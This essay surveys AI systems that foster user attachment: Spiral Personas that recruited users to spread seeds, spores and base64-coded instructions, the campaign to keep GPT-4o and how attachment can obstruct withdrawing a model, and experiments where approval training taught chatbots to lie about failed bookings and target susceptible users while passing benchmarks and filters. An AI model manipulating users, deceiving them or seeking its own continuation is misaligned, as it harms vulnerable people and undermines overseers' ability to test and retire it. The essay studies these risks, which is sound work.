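OpenAI published a model answer for ChatGPT to give a user who says, roughly, that they like talking to it more than to their friends. The answer thanks the user, adds "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", explains that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A non-compliant reply might be: "I feel the same way. Your friends never really listen to you, and you don't need them while you have me." A competent grader would fail that reply because it disparages the user's friends and offers the chatbot in their place.

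In the good answer, the AI also offers to be there "anytime" and ends with a question, which invites another message. Neither is a fault in itself. A therapist might ask the same question, and the man's answer could help him understand why he finds his friends tiring. But many replies like this can together encourage emotional reliance.

Over the next two months the man might have several conversations with the chatbot. He dreads a dinner with friends, and it suggests going for an hour and offers to hear about it afterwards. He says a friend kept interrupting him, and it answers that wanting to be heard is natural. The following week it brings up the dinner and asks whether the friend has apologised. He wonders whether to skip the next dinner, and it tells him it's fine to rest when he feels drained and that he can suggest another date. Then he confesses something he has told nobody else.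 It says it is glad he trusted it, and mentions that he might tell a friend when he feels ready.

A grader could reasonably pass every one of these replies, because the chatbot never asks for exclusivity and in several of them encourages contact with other people. By the end, though, the man brings all his troubles to the chatbot, holds a grudge that its question helped prolong, and has stopped going to the dinners. OpenAI's simulated conversations might detect some of this gradual change if it happened within one long exchange, especially if the grader considered the earlier messages. They are less likely to detect it when it happens over several weeks, across dozens of short exchanges linked by memory.

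The scores would also be the same whether the replies came from training that rewarded return visits or from a system that sought the man's loyalty for a purpose of its own. A better test would follow a simulated user for weeks, keep the model's memory between conversations, and count how often the simulated user still sees his friends. The result would still depend heavily on how the designers expected a lonely person to respond.

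## AI personas that recruited their users in 2025

In the spring and summer of 2025, some users acted on their chatbots' behalf. They opened forums for the chatbots, posted manifestos that the chatbots had written, and campaigned for AI rights. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, described these users that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong. She calls the characters they served "Spiral Personas", after an image that recurs in their writing. She calls their loose, quasi-religious ideology Spiralism. In it, the spiral stands for unity among AIs, self-awareness and growth.

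### How Lopez found her cases

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She used no AI to find or record cases, in case a model sabotaged the work. She had recorded 115 cases by the time readers asked about numbers, and not all of them involved delusions. She guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 cases in total, but had little confidence in that figure. That would be between one in 250,000 and one in 50,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that spring.

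Her method finds people who post about such a persona, so her count misses anyone who talked to one and told nobody. She also has no figure for how many users met a similar persona and ignored it. She had very few full transcripts, so she usually could not tell how much prompting had come before a persona appeared. Her dates are based on when accounts started to post about a persona.

One reader objected that she had no data for her claim that most cases were clearly harmful. She agreed that she might have overstated it and edited the post. Her March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, again describes most cases as apparently harmful but gives no count.

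### From awakening to project

The typical case begins in early or mid April 2025. A Reddit user, sometimes with a long-dormant account, reports that ChatGPT has "awakened" or that an entity has emerged in their conversations. By May the user is introducing the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a short preamble followed by a long statement from the persona about its consciousness. People on these forums call the pair a "dyad". The user stops posting about earlier interests, the chatbot writes most of the posts, and the relationship often becomes romantic.

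The project stage follows around June. By July, some users do little more than paste their persona's text into a forum, where another user's persona replies. Lopez arranged the stages by month partly for clarity, and notes that their order and timing vary.

According to CivAI, about 30% of the 115 cases (roughly 35) involved projects, such as a forum or a manifesto. Lopez considers this high given the work involved. But these projects make cases easier to find, so the share among all users with such a persona is probably lower.

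Many projects helped the personas spread or persist. Users tested and published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also compiled "spores", collections of information that define one persona so it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Others set up subreddits, Discord servers and websites to promote Spiralism. Many of the manifestos were openly intended for the training data of future models. Users who campaigned for AI rights posted bills of rights that included memory and continuity, because the personas often described the end of a conversation as painful.

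In one exchange, two personas shared a description of base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, and then wrote only in base64. Lopez decoded the messages and found a ban on lethal force, along with instructions on how often to post on several platforms and what roles recruits should take. She presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were passing on. Base64 offers no real secrecy, because anyone can decode it in seconds, but the exchange suggests how far some users would go along with a persona.

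Moderators of ordinary subreddits quickly removed these posts, but this did little to discourage the people posting them. These users showed a modest kind of devotion, giving up time and former interests to act for the persona. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes a cult-like community, but Lopez saw less cohesion. Many of the users' own subreddits had about ten subscribers and no active member except the founder, and most users had little interest in anyone's AI but their own.

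### Which update was responsible

Many people blamed these personas on the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Lopez found almost no matching cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a sudden increase at the very start of April. OpenAI did not begin rolling out the withdrawn update until 24 April, so it could not have started the increase. She thinks an update on 27 March is the more likely cause. She also suspects a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT refer to past chats, and users themselves attribute the personas to this feature. But its release also came after the increase had begun, so it could have started the increase only if OpenAI had already been testing it widely.

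The March update appears to be GG, the version OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April update. If Lopez is right, the rollback returned users to the model that had triggered the problem.

A case outside her collection fits the early date. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who used ChatGPT for her scripts. In early April 2025 it began telling her that it had been with her through many lifetimes and that she lived in "spiral time". It named itself Solara, and she soon talked to it for more than 10 hours a day. It twice sent her to meet a soulmate who did not exist, at a beach on 27 April and at a bookshop in May. In Bond's account, though, Solara never asked Small to do anything for AIs, so a persona can have the mystical manner without recruiting its user.

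The evidence against the April update as the cause is stronger than the evidence for the 27 March update. People post about a persona after the conversations that produced it, so the real start may have been even earlier. The emails Altman received from users in March also suggest an earlier start. A popular seed prompt that began to circulate around 1 April could also have caused a sudden increase without any change in the model.

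### Competing explanations

Lopez thinks the agent is the persona rather than the underlying model. A model that learns to predict human writing has to represent authors with goals and feelings, and she argues that a persona represented in enough detail may pursue goals for similar reasons. This would explain why people with very different backgrounds ended up posting about the same few subjects. She takes the possibility of a deliberate takeover attempt seriously, but thinks it more likely that human-like, mostly non-malicious personas stumbled on habits that spread them and harmed their users.

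If the personas have interests, they should keep steering towards those interests even when users want something else. Lopez also expects that they would give up harmful tactics if they had better options, such as their own computing time. But she observed that a few personas oppose Spiralism and seem simply to mirror their users' views, which counts against this explanation.

Raymond Douglas extends the comparison with parasites in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the thing that reproduces is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spread in ways that harmed the user.

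A biological parasite that takes too much from its host may kill it before spreading. Douglas applies this trade-off to the ways the text spreads. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because the user has to keep functioning for months. A pattern that spreads through training data can do more harm, since it needs the user only until the manifesto is online.

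He predicts that distinct strains will appear within about a year for different platforms and kinds of people. Other imagery should replace spirals, but behaviour that helps the pattern spread, such as seeking continuity, should remain. If developers suppress the obvious versions, subtler ones should appear within months. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, he would count that as evidence against strong selection.

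A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objected that new cases largely stopped when GPT-4o disappeared, which suggests the behaviour came from that model's training and could not easily spread to other models. Lopez reports in her CivAI update that GPT-4o produced Spiralist themes without a seed and with little encouragement. She also points out that Anthropic found conversations between copies of Claude drifting towards mysticism, with no user to please.

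A seed may therefore carry little information and merely trigger a tendency the model already has. Douglas suggests that a better analogy might be prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold. If so, very different seeds should bring out much the same persona from a given model.

The personas may arise from mutual role-play, in which a user hints at a mystical story, the model continues it, the user mistakes the continuation for a discovery, and each reply takes the story a little further. This explanation does not require the persona to be an agent or a parasite. It predicts that personas will follow cues in the conversation and rarely appear without them.

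The best single test of it is a transcript of about 100,000 words, the only one Lopez had found that seemed to show a case from start to finish. It begins with a seed the user pasted in. In *How AI Manipulates*, Lopez saw signs of deliberate manipulation in the transcript, since the chatbot kept encouraging the user to become someone who acts in the world, and he went on to promote a seed of his own.

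A commenter read the same opening differently. ChatGPT had first called the character a useful fiction, and it gave only vague answers when the man asked for its true self. It started describing his hidden nature after he told it to guess personal things about him, and then built on whatever he encouraged. This seems the more natural reading of the opening, though it doesn't settle what happened later. Lopez replied that where an intention comes from may not matter much, because a more capable model that continued a story about manipulation would still manipulate the user.

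Small insists that she never prompted role-play. But she was writing fiction with ChatGPT and had long been interested in New Age ideas, and both could have influenced its responses without her asking for role-play. She told Bond that the chatbot had reflected what she wanted to hear and expanded on it.

Commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, nostalgebraist argued that users who believe a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post its appeals, and may see this as humanitarian aid. He compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replied that many users were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged, and that a parasite can be harmful even if its host has good motives.

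If users act mainly out of altruism, they should stop helping the persona once they no longer believe in it, even if it keeps asking. Some accounts of recovery fit this. Lopez found that an especially blatant lie often brought people out of the belief. One user quoted by CivAI had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged its claims. ChatGPT then said it had been trying to please the user. Lopez warns that this confession may have been another attempt to please.

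More than one of these explanations can be true. Role-play might create a persona, and its user might publish a seed out of altruism, while selection determines which seeds spread. But these groups would be a deliberately built following only if the personas had aims of their own.

### Evidence from 2026

Complete conversations are better evidence than Reddit posts. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations whose model they could identify or estimate were with GPT-4o. They used a language model to label the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 77.9% of the time.

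In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest itself within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. We would expect mutual role-play to escalate like this, although a persona that wanted to keep its user might respond the same way.

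Some participants invented rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions, and many feared that it would be erased. One user asked for a text that would maintain the chatbot's personality despite safeguards, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The text worked much like one of Lopez's spores, except that the user had asked for it. Moore and colleagues did not set out to test Lopez's account, and many of their participants came from a support group, so the study cannot show how common any of this is.

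Other findings suggest that the choice of model matters. Research assistants who read conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, noted that GPT-4o claimed consciousness in one and told the user to "stay with me". GPT-5, they noted, calmed a user's delusional impulses and avoided such claims. But Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in GPT-5's conversations, and about half the seeds that Lopez tried on it produced a persona of roughly the expected kind.

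Lopez reports in her update that about half the accounts she was tracking stopped posting Spiralist material after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. This is a weak test, because some users would have lost interest anyway, and OpenAI restored the model within days after users campaigned for its return. Testing Douglas's predictions would require following particular texts across platforms and models and recording how they change.

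Loyal and active groups have formed around AI personas, but so far nobody has shown that any system planned this. A chatbot that called itself conscious, a memory that kept the story going, and users who wanted to help may have been enough.

### What the safeguards of 2025 could have seen

OpenAI had little in place that spring to detect these groups. Its investigators of foreign influence operations might have noticed the same odd vocabulary across many accounts, but they would have found real people posting openly about something they believed. In an A/B test, a user like Small would have counted as a success because she kept coming back.

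Reddit's moderators saw the personas but treated the manifestos as spam. Removing the manifestos often led users to start their own forums, where nobody would object.

According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI described changes in August 2025 that included directing users to crisis services and sending conversations for human review when a user showed a risk of physical harm. A cheerful user who wanted help with a website for his persona would have triggered neither measure. The emotional reliance tests that OpenAI added that autumn might have caught a persona that disparaged the user's friends but missed one that only asked him to post a manifesto.

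The pattern was visible mainly when comparing users, because people with no apparent connection were doing the same unusual things for their chatbots. Lopez found it from outside OpenAI in about a month of work. OpenAI had the conversations and could probably have found it sooner by comparing them.

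## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Most of the users Lopez described cared only about their own persona. In August 2025 a public campaign formed in support of the underlying model, GPT-4o, after OpenAI withdrew it.

### Removal, restoration and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested on Reddit and under the hashtag #keep4o on X, and within days Sam Altman restored the model for paying subscribers. In The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Nick Turley called the removal "a miss" and said that the "level of attachment" had surprised him. He said OpenAI had wanted to simplify the choice of models for 700 million weekly users, most of whom only used the default, which suggests that the removal was a product decision rather than a safety measure.

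Only subscribers, who paid at least $20 a month, got GPT-4o back, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

The dispute continued that autumn, partly because ChatGPT had begun switching some sensitive conversations to other models. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, describes a late-October livestream in which questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now.

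On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing by ChatGPT users.

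The retirement covered ChatGPT but not the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users turned to the API to make their own replacements. Business and education customers also kept GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that GPT-4o will leave the API on 14 January 2027.

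### How many people still chose it

OpenAI did not give the total number of users behind its 0.1% figure. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) applied the percentage to 800 million users and got 800,000 people. But 800 million appears to be a count of weekly users, while OpenAI was describing daily choices. Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimated 100 million daily users, which fits OpenAI's wording better, and got 100,000. The real number could be anywhere between these two results, and 800,000 is best treated as an upper limit.

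Campaigners object that most of the people in the total were free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The 0.1% figure also does not measure how many people were attached to the model. It includes people who used GPT-4o every day to write product descriptions, but usually leaves out those who confided in it once a week.

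### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post and found relational attachment in 402 posts (27%), dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks in 192 (13%), and both in 93. Some users were attached to a persona that they thought only this model could produce, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

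The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so the 27% is a share of posts, not of people. More than half the posts fit none of the study's ten categories.

Lai also examined why private grief became a public protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The increase was clearest among 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made such claims. Someone who says that a company forced a change on them is close to claiming a right, so the two kinds of language may express the same complaint. Lai reports an association and warns that the group of 31 is small, but the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) cites the study as proof that the revolt was mathematically predictable.

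*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses a much larger collection, which covers the whole campaign up to the end of March 2026. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, and used GPT-4o mini to sort the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify. The most common main theme was OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company (15.30%), followed by personal experiences with the model (14.89%). Collective action, such as circulating petitions, was the main theme of 10.91%, and user rights and AI governance of 9.69%. Only 2.32% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

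Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to the model. These shares are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using one human coder on 200 posts. Also, nearly 23% of the classifiable posts fitted no theme.

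Still, both studies suggest a small and persistent group. Wu's 6,270 accounts, counted over eight months, would equal between 0.8% and 6% of the people who were choosing GPT-4o each day in January. The largest petition drew more support, with 23,930 signatures, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese article from October 2026. The same article reports only 472 signatures on another petition, which asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in February, with hundreds of paper cranes. Users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Most of this required little of the participants, so it shows at most mild devotion.

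### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six scales.

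Average empathy scores did not differ significantly in statistical terms, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognizing a crisis (9.20 versus 8.41) but lower on avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 versus 9.70). In the most worrying result, from a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score averaged 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

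These results do not show that users imagined the change. The two newer models tested were small or specialised versions, not the full-sized GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 that paying users were offered in place of GPT-4o. The scoring tool belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded, and nobody has yet compared its scores with clinicians' ratings. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. A reply can also recognise someone's feelings but lack the playfulness the person had come to enjoy. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The crisis scores are a better reason to prefer the newer models, although the result for the 17-year-old comes from five runs per model.

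### The users' case

Losing GPT-4o disrupted some users' work. One person in Lai's sample called the model a partner in a creative business and described its removal without notice as "a huge blow". Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on it for creative collaboration and long role-play, and who found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. A newer model's better coding scores don't make up for this, and months spent learning how to get good results from one model may be of no use with the next.

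Subscribers had also paid for a service that let them choose between models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treats part of the anger as ordinary resistance to change in a product with hundreds of millions of users, which can be explained without emotional dependence. The complaint about short notice also seems fair, since Altman had promised plenty of notice and OpenAI gave 15 days.

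Many campaigners resented being treated as ill. Wu counted 3,563 posts that objected to stigma, including the portrayal of users as addicted or delusional. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. If his account is accurate, relying on the model emotionally helped him greatly and brought him closer to other people.

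The campaign's own survey of 604 users also supports this. Three quarters said that GPT-4o had increased their human connections, and only 1% said that their social lives had got worse. However, satisfied users were probably the most likely to answer, and people who are overreliant may not recognise it, so the survey cannot show that GPT-4o was harmless. Still, someone can write a post mourning the model without being ill.

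OpenAI made the dispute more bitter than it needed to be. Wu recounts that presenters at the GPT-5 launch had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon".

### Attachment as an obstacle to withdrawal

There is a serious argument behind that employee's crude remark. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) warns that attachment can make later changes to a model, including safety changes, politically or commercially difficult. This can be true even if every user is healthy and sincere. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model needs to be able to withdraw it, and a delay may harm people other than those who asked for it.

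GPT-4o is a partial example. Its supporters delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, from August to February. OpenAI kept offering it to subscribers even though the company already regarded GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, and by October Altman was saying publicly that GPT-4o harmed some users.

The campaign's power was limited, though. Restoring the model pleased paying customers, so in August OpenAI had a commercial reason to give in. In February the campaigners posted more than ever, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then it had newer models, few people were choosing GPT-4o, and the lawsuits had made keeping it riskier. A small group seems to have delayed the retirement while a delay did the company little harm.

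There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to bring about the campaign. Users had many motives of their own, including lost work and love for a persona. But Lai and Wu studied public posts, so neither could have seen whether the model encouraged anyone to campaign. OpenAI could search its records for cases where the model did so unprompted, and compare how often they occurred in the weeks before and after the announcement.

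A system that did want to avoid shutdown would benefit from the same reaction, and might need fewer supporters than one would expect. The English-language posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and cover the days when OpenAI reversed its decision. However, other people were also protesting on Reddit and in other languages.

### Retiring a model with less resistance

After restoring GPT-4o, Altman said that OpenAI would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it. This gave users who feared losing a companion a reason to talk to it more, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about dependence should want. It would be better to set a retirement date when a model is released, before anyone is attached to it. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that OpenAI moved towards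 scheduled retirements after the August protest.

Advance notice of a model's retirement gives users time to move their work, but it also gives them time to organise a campaign, and a dangerous model may need to be withdrawn immediately. A developer could therefore give months of notice for ordinary retirements and none for safety withdrawals, which would follow published criteria. The developer would also say in advance that protest alone could not reverse a safety withdrawal.

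Lai suggests "end-of-life" pathways, such as archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An archive of past conversations carries little risk. Continued access is reasonable if a model is just old, but it defeats the purpose of retiring a harmful one. Moving a persona to a safer model could spare its user some grief, but would also preserve the attachment, which is a drawback if the user relies on the persona too much.

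Some campaigners now want more than access. In July 2026, ITHome reports, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, apparently the sycophantic version that OpenAI had restored that spring. Once the weights were public, nobody could withdraw the model. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete them. Such a promise would cost OpenAI little and would address the fear that a companion is gone forever, without requiring OpenAI to keep the model in use.

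What a model tells users about its own retirement also matters. Campaigners claim that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If so, the instruction may have discouraged the model from urging users to oppose its retirement, but campaigners saw it as manipulation through something they trusted. Having the model plainly state the retirement date and the alternatives would have been easier to defend.

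Even a retirement announced in advance will meet some resistance. According to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), OpenAI gave a month's notice on 10 November 2026 that it would retire an older ChatGPT voice mode. The petitioners want it kept permanently, mostly for practical reasons, including accessibility for disabled users.

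## Experiments with AI trained or steered to win users over

People who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had chosen to use it, so researchers can't tell from their posts whether the model made them attached or whether people inclined to attachment preferred it. To find out, researchers need to change how an AI behaves and compare how users respond.

### Training a chatbot on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as OpenAI partly did in spring 2025. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chatbot and rated its replies, and the researchers trained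 it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four settings. In the therapy setting, a user confessed to a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. In the other two settings, users asked about political issues or whether to try something risky.

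Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every situation. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging people to take drugs, claiming that failed bookings had gone through and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family changed in much the same way.

At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore made a second version of the therapy setting in which only some users were susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not mention gullibility.

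### Why 2% of users can be enough

A hypothetical chatbot has 98 ordinary users and two susceptible ones, all asking about a habit that harms them. Ordinary users approve of frank advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 30% of the time. For the susceptible users, the figures are 30% and 90%.

| The chatbot's policy | Approval from 98 ordinary users | Approval from 2 susceptible users | Average approval |
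|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The model gets the highest average approval by encouraging only the two susceptible users, and this would be true however small their share was. The gain is only 1.2 percentage points, which a developer might welcome as a slight improvement in an A/B test. But training adjusts the model on individual conversations, and encouragement earns 60 points more approval than frankness when the user is susceptible.

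The policy depends on the chatbot telling susceptible users from ordinary ones. It loses 50 points of approval for each ordinary user it mistakes for a susceptible one. Even if it identifies every susceptible user, it does worse than a frank chatbot once it misjudges more than about 2.4% of ordinary users. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more evidence for this judgement than one that keeps no memory of its users.

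### Tests and remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they rarely elicit it.

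As one remedy, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The model's benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was good at spotting open encouragement of violence but much worse at spotting this kind of steering.

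A developer would therefore do better to test a model on conversations with the kinds of users included in its training, and to report the results for vulnerable users separately. OpenAI's later tests for emotional reliance do simulate difficult conversations with attached users, but an average over all of them could still hide a small group whom the model treats much worse.

The study had no human participants. The researchers simulated susceptible users who would reward harmful replies. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The chatbot also won approval rather than attachment, so the experiment is better evidence of how a system might select people than of how it might keep them.

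### Later work on selective treatment

There seems to be no direct replication with real users, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model on their positive and negative ratings. This training significantly increased positive feedback in live A/B tests, and also gave the model new ways to game the reward. The basic incentive therefore exists outside simulations, though a rise in overall feedback does not show whether a model singles out particular users.

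Training for approval can also change how a model treats all users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examined a model trained to be empathetic towards a mix of users, some of whom were at fault in the situations they described. The model could still tell who was at fault, but it became more willing to endorse users in both groups, including those who had explicitly asked for the opposite. One likely reason is that it was rewarded for satisfying every user. In the earlier therapy experiment, independent users marked the chatbot down for harmful encouragement, which gave it a reason to treat users differently. A general drift towards leniency should be much easier to detect than leniency towards only some users, because it shows up in an average.

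Another possible source of unequal treatment is the reward model, which scores replies in place of a person. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave three reward models the same replies to 127 questions, attached to different user profiles. One model gave replies to distressed users higher scores than replies to any other group, while another gave them the lowest scores. The paper infers that a chatbot trained with the first model would learn to prioritise vulnerable people. This inference is too strong, because raising the scores of all replies to a distressed user would not necessarily change which reply scores best.

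A company's instructions can also lead a model to press harder on vulnerable people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 assistants that had been given a commercial goal by the business using them, such as selling a costlier option, and 14 pursued it. Nine open-source models pushed the goal in 54.1% of replies when the instruction was overt, compared with 13.9% when they had no such goal. They exploited customers who mentioned emotional distress 6.7 percentage points more often than similar customers who did not. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. Both differences grew when the instructions included an incentive.

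The businesses in this study gave the models a goal, and the models varied greatly in how often they pushed it. GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31.3% when the instruction was overt, but put less pressure on customers who were short of money. Models can therefore avoid singling out vulnerable people for pressure.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

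Attachment takes longer to study because it develops through repeated contact. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports two trials with 3,534 people in Britain. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the trials. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the earlier paper that introduced the term "social reward hacking".

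The researchers used a steering vector to change the manner of Llama-3.1-70B. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Developers can use such vectors to monitor a model, but the researchers added theirs to the model's activations to make it more relationship-seeking, or subtracted it to make the model more distant. They found the direction by training on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. In a relationship-seeking reply, the model might joke, express simulated emotion, claim to have lived through something similar or confide in the user.

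The trials used five steering strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest). A written instruction could have made the model similarly warm or cold, but users can undo that effect by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated tests, such requests barely affected the steered model, even at strengths beyond those used in the trials.

In the main trial, 1,996 adults had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed until the end. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

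After a month, participants with relationship-seeking models scored higher on every questionnaire measure of attachment than those with relationship-avoiding models. On 100-point scales, their average scores were 10.3 points higher for feeling understood, 6.0 for sadness when the week's conversations ended, 2.7 for reliance (which included wishing to talk to the AI between sessions) and 2.5 for comfort with sharing personal thoughts. Participants were assigned to models at random, so the models' behaviour caused these differences. The average differences were modest, and most participants still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend.

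The warmer models became less appealing as participants' attachment grew. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder models at the first session but only 4 points more at the twentieth, and never found them more helpful overall. Participants' sadness at parting increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warmer models. Those who had used the warmer models also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect in the single-session trial.

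People may exaggerate their feelings in a questionnaire, so the researchers also let them choose at the end between leaving immediately and taking time to say goodbye to the AI. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye. The rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

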